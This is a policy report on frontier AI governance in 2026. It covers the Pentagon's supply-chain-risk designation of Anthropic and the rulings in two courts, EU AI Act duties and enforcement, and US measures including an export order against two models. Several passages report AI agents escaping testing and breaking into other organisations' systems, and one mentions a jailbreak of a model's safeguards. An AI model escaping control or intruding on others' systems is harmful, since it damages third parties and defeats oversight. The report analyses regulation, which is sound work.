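Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and kill people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and couldn't alter the model or shut it down after delivery.

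A developer can also limit what customers can do with a model by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The difference between a contract term and a trained refusal later became important in court.

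In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. This was a purchasing rule like those for civilian agencies, except that it required officials to demand fewer limits on the product.

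Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that current AI could not perform some uses safely and reliably.

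### What the government did next

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with a military contract from using Claude in its payroll office.

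The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off access within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

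No deal followed. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws send challenges to different places.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the government must fear | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
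| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | 26 March: measures blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation stays in place for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Section 3252 also didn't fit the facts, because it concerns hostile sabotage and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael partly blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

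The government's conduct counted heavily against it. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. Michael was still negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. By the time Lin ruled in August, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. But Lin left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

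The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the other law. Its majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that a future version of Claude would refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary.

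Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

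The majority's reading is very broad. Frontier developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so under this reading most developers would be "manipulating" their products. They would still have some protection, because the secretary must also find that excluding a developer is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The strength of that protection depends on how closely judges examine those findings.

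The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two laws are worded differently. That explains why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech, where Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim on much the same events.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that, for Anthropic's customers, the government "only had to win once". The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and contractors can still use Claude in their other business.

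Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a prediction.

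### How much money was at stake

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company said government agency contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If the Pentagon had paid the full $100 million in a year, Anthropic's total revenue that year would have to be more than $10 billion for government contracts to make up less than 1% of it.

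The 1% figure may understate the government's importance as a customer. The Pentagon got its version of Claude through Anthropic's partners, and the prospectus figure may not count such sales. Agencies had also been cutting off Claude for months before Anthropic published the figure. Even if the true share were 3%, the government would have little influence over how Anthropic builds its models if all it offered were its own contracts. Suppose the government bought only from developers that delayed every new model for an extra safety test. If the delay cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 2% of its sales, the company would lose $200 million a year to keep a contract worth $100 million. It would do better to give up the contract.

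The government had far more influence through other companies than through its own agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

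Anthropic made that estimate while trying to show a court how badly it had been hurt, and it assumed that the whole ban would survive. In April the D.C. Circuit saw a smaller danger, "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Later events fit the court's view better. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while the designation the court had upheld was still in force.

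The pressure also did not change Anthropic's terms. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that the company was still refusing to permit uses the department needed. The government's need for Anthropic's models weakened its position. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of CNBC's reporting. The National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, according to news reports in April.

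The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Claude, and Anthropic's two restrictions protected people only from what the Pentagon might do with it. Neither side was trying to set a safety rule for other people's models, and the dispute did not change the model that customers such as banks and hospitals used. The US government did affect every customer in June, when it placed export restrictions on two new Anthropic models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide until the government lifted the restrictions.

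### Who should set limits on military use

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's managers. Anyone worried that a few private companies hold too much power should be wary of letting one of them decide what an army may lawfully do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its technology.

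If attacking aircraft are seconds away and the law allows an automated response, a commander has no time to telephone a software company for permission. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted a role in operations beyond its usage terms. Michael has also argued that the limits would extend to weapons makers that rely on Claude. On CNBC, however, he described bans on "battlefield management" and "weapons development", which are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

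Anthropic's best reply is that a use can be lawful and still be a bad idea. The developer knows how its model fails, and Anthropic judged that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control. On surveillance, it argued that Congress wrote existing law before AI could do so much with information about Americans. An "all lawful uses" clause would let the government benefit from the gaps in that law. The company also wasn't forcing the military to do anything, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from.

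The democratic argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to punish a company that declines a sale. Still, Anthropic's position is a poor substitute for law, even for people who agree with both of its limits. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a limit in one supplier's contract lasts only until the customer finds another supplier. If Congress wrote the same limit into law, the Pentagon would have to follow it whichever model it bought.

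## The European Union's AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Union has written duties for frontier developers into law, even though almost none of those developers are European. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Only the Commission enforces these duties, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of a separate one in each of the 27 member states.

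### Which foreign developers the Act covers

Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* says the Act's duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company can do this by selling access online or by giving the model away. A Californian company that lets customers in Germany use its model through an API is therefore a "provider", the Act's word for a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name.

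The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above that compute threshold may still be too specialised to count, and one below it may be versatile enough.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. The Office can therefore question someone within its jurisdiction even when the model and its engineers are outside the EU.

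Every provider must document its model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to Sorbonne University's copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

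### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and the lower threshold of 10²³ in about seven hours.

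The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute suggests, and the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. If better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, the Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, which is much easier than amending a treaty.

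A developer of such a model has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control, hacking, and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It must also secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

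*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI. But the Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. If an agent enters a company's network and does little damage, the developer can argue that it has nothing to report, even though the same behaviour might do great damage next time.

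### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open, such as how quickly a developer must report to avoid "undue delay". Independent experts filled in some of these details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

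act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Commitment 9 of the safety chapter requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, not only after release. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code sets a deadline of five days after the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia, but even this deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the report goes to regulators and not to the victim.

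OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports the best-known refusal, by Meta, which complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

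A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. It loses a convenient way to prove that it complies, and perhaps some leniency, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing also brings duties that the Act doesn't spell out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55, which lists the duties for the most capable models, requires evaluation without mentioning outsiders. The Code provides for outside testing, with exceptions, so Meta, which refused to sign, could contest a demand for it more easily than OpenAI, which signed.

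### The Commission's powers and the size of the fine

The Commission can require documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may work through an API or ask for the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as reserving the last three steps for "extreme cases".

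The European Commission's *Article 101*, an online copy of the Act's text on fines, lists four grounds for fining a developer: breaking the Act's rules, failing to provide information or giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a requested measure. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, so the 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million.

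| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The limit can therefore be much harsher for a small developer than for a large one, although the fine must also be proportionate. Freshfields notes that turnover means that of the whole group, so Google couldn't reduce a fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €40 billion, its maximum fine in the second year would be €300 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover.

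Before it fines a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can prove compliance than from a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He is probably right about large developers. If a company with €40 billion in turnover made 15% of its sales in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €6 billion in revenue, five times the maximum fine.

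### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

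One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but these were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 101 has no such exception for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored the letter would at least have risked a fine.

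The Office then turned to the incidents in which AI agents had entered other organisations' systems. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report about a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to meet the Act's reporting requirement, but notes that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

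OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these inadequate and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent more questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

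The Commission had received both companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials plan to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, no order to withdraw a model and no fine under these rules.

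Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't punish anyone. It had already obtained answers from OpenAI and Anthropic under threat of a fine for misleading ones, and Australia's parliamentary committee couldn't demand such answers. But Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, makes a fair point that information requests are necessary but not enough. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who warns that a developer can say it has shut down the model in question and moved to another. A recall order would then achieve nothing. Pandit wants the Commission to spell out in advance what it can demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem.

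### Models in testing and models used only inside the company

The proceedings could fail because the agents were being tested, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. A model that escapes from a laboratory may harm people without ever having been put on the market.

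The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that the safety duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

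The two statements are consistent if the duties cover a model's whole life only when the company eventually sells it in the EU, and if an escape can bring other models under the Act. The second condition is weaker, since hacking a company isn't obviously the same as placing a product on the market. But the Act says that testing "in real world conditions" falls outside the research exemption, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet is in such conditions. OpenAI could answer that the Act defines this kind of testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the agent to attack Hugging Face.

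Another argument, which doesn't depend on the escape, is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be much stronger if one of the models involved were already on sale in the EU, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available there.

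Internal deployment raises the same problem. The Act's preamble suggests that its model duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service the company offers to others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next chatbot. The AI Office could call that work essential to a product sold in Europe. The developer could reply that it sells the chatbot, not the model that helped write it. If the developer later sells the internal model too, the Commission can look back at how it was developed. If it never does, the Act may not cover the developer's most powerful model.

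### Models withheld from Europe and open weights

A developer can also avoid the duties for a model by explicitly excluding its distribution in the EU. According to PPC Land, the developer then isn't responsible if another company uses the model there. For example, if a Texan developer's licence forbids European use and a Dutch firm builds the model into its product anyway, the Dutch firm becomes responsible as the provider, although it didn't train the model and may know very little about how it works.

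This gap leaves Europeans exposed to some of the risks. An attacker can use a model to write malicious software that harms a hospital in Lyon, even if no one in France can buy the model.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it and reduce its risks even if the model has an open licence. But a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that alters a copy becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing the model's safeguards usually takes only a tiny fraction of that.

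### Who does the supervising

The AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The August requests on training data alone went to more than 30 companies, so the Office has little more than one safety official per company. Most of those companies don't build frontier models, so the Office can assign more staff to each of the few that do.

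A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Outside experts can explain a test result, but most have other jobs and can't watch a developer's computers every day. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has strong enough legal powers but needs more money, expertise and political backing.

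Tips from insiders could make up for some of the missing staff. Help Net Security describes a secure inbox where a developer's engineers and contractors can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A firm that builds its product on another developer's model can formally complain about that developer. The general complaints form doesn't accept complaints about the model duties, so the victim of an escaped agent might have no formal way to complain unless it also built on that developer's models.

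### Does access to the European market change models elsewhere?

The EU has about 450 million people, and companies may find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide, and in 2023 Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C charging in every country before an EU deadline.

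Frontier training seems a good candidate for the same effect. A frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If the developer tests its model for weapons knowledge or protects the weights from theft to satisfy the AI Office, people outside Europe benefit too. The effect seems less likely for filters and product features, which a company can switch on or off by country at little cost.

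The number of American companies that signed the Code fits Bradford's theory, but it doesn't prove that the Act changed how they build models. OpenAI and Anthropic had published risk plans before the Code existed. Both also had their incidents in 2026, months after the Act's duties began to apply.

Some companies have responded to EU rules by holding products back. In 2024 Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple a competition law. These cases show that withholding products from the EU is a realistic option, but they are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

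The invented developer has €40 billion in turnover and makes 15% of its sales in the EU. Suppose the Act's tests delay each new model by a few weeks, and the developer loses 2% of sales in every market where the delay applies.

| Choice | Cost each year |
|---|---|
| Delay the model worldwide | €800 million in lost sales |
| Delay it only in the EU | €120 million in lost sales |
| Leave the EU | €6 billion in lost sales |

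The EU has far more influence over this company than the Pentagon had over Anthropic through its contract. The company won't leave Europe over a delay, but it has no commercial reason to delay the American release too, so its cheapest option is to release the model in Europe a few weeks later. The Act would then protect only Europeans from an untested release, because people elsewhere would get the model first. The Act does more for people outside Europe through duties that the company can't divide by country, such as securing the model's weights.

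**Pressure from Washington.** President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission has fined American companies since then, including Google, for €2.95 billion in a competition case that September. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. European businesses wanted a delay too, so American pressure may not be the reason for it.

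A recall would be a much harder decision than a fine. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw its leading model, European businesses and hospitals that had built software on it would lose access on the same day. The US government could also retaliate by restricting the chips that European developers need. The Commission might accept those consequences after a catastrophe, but it would find them much harder to justify based only on a worrying test result.

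## United States federal policy, from reporting duties to voluntary agreements

The European Commission can keep an American company's model off the European market, but it has little control over what the company does at home. The US government is in a much stronger position because most leading developers are based in the United States. Since 2023 it has tried a compulsory reporting rule, a voluntary review of new models, an emergency order against one company and a signed pledge. None of these is based on a law that Congress wrote for frontier AI.

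### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a sufficiently large model. The company had to describe the training run, say who held the model's weights and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

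Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer with 10,000 chips in the EU example would need about 290 days to reach it. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would pass 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Officials could therefore learn about a cluster capable of training a frontier model before anyone started the training.

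Biden had no AI statute, so he used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting presidents direct factories to fill military orders. It also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that Congress meant this power for occasional surveys, not permanent supervision of an industry.

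In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring companies to submit reports, including safety test results. Commerce later proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't judge how much officials learned. Probably few of the models released in those months used as many as 10²⁶ operations in training, although companies also had to report plans for larger models. The order gave Commerce no power to delay a model's release, even if a company reported an alarming test result.

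President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, reproduced by Counsel Stack, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The Defense Production Act remained in force because only Congress can repeal it, and Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

### A voluntary review before release

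By May 2026 the administration was drafting its own oversight order. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although the draft ruled out compulsory licensing. It would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump postponed the signing because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

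Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might therefore not qualify. Developers can ask whether their model counts, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose the partners who get early access. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

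Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they presented the result at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so the details here come from reports and unnamed sources cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review they would keep it in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access.

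The last condition would also restrict a developer's internal use of the model, at least for a month. But the developer could already have been using the model for months before submitting it.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Some smaller American developers dislike the exclusion because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

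Critics disagree about what is wrong with the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objects that a rulebook only the companies can read can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints could be right, because a review without published standards is hard for the public to check, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse one.

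### The order against Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, his administration showed that it could also act without a company's agreement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

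The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the evidence as a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic argued that other companies' public models could find them too. The published evidence is not enough for outsiders to settle the dispute.

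Export law lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly against shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But the law controls exports, and it is not obvious that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

Export controls would fairly clearly apply if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of the weights, because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Ordinary customers receive only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls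 to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce could answer that access to a model slowly exports the technology, because a foreign rival can collect millions of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The essay replies that a determined engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rules don't cover that version. Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, although its letter covered foreigners from every country.

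The software company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. DW reports that Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that this was the compulsory approval regime the June order had disclaimed. Legally it wasn't, because section 3(c) limits only its own part of the order, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have. But the argument is sound in practice, because a developer that has seen Commerce switch off a competitor's product in an afternoon has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for a voluntary delay.

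Export law is still a poor tool for safety. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, its American staff could have kept using Fable, and it could have kept selling the model to Americans, even those who intended to break into a hospital's network. The order also came after release, when Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people already had access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. It proposes four layers of controls for a company that develops and deploys frontier models:

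1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

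The first layer includes training, so the accord covers models before release. It also mentions the type of incident in which several companies' agents had entered other organisations' systems. Basu (2026) summarises the terms more critically in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

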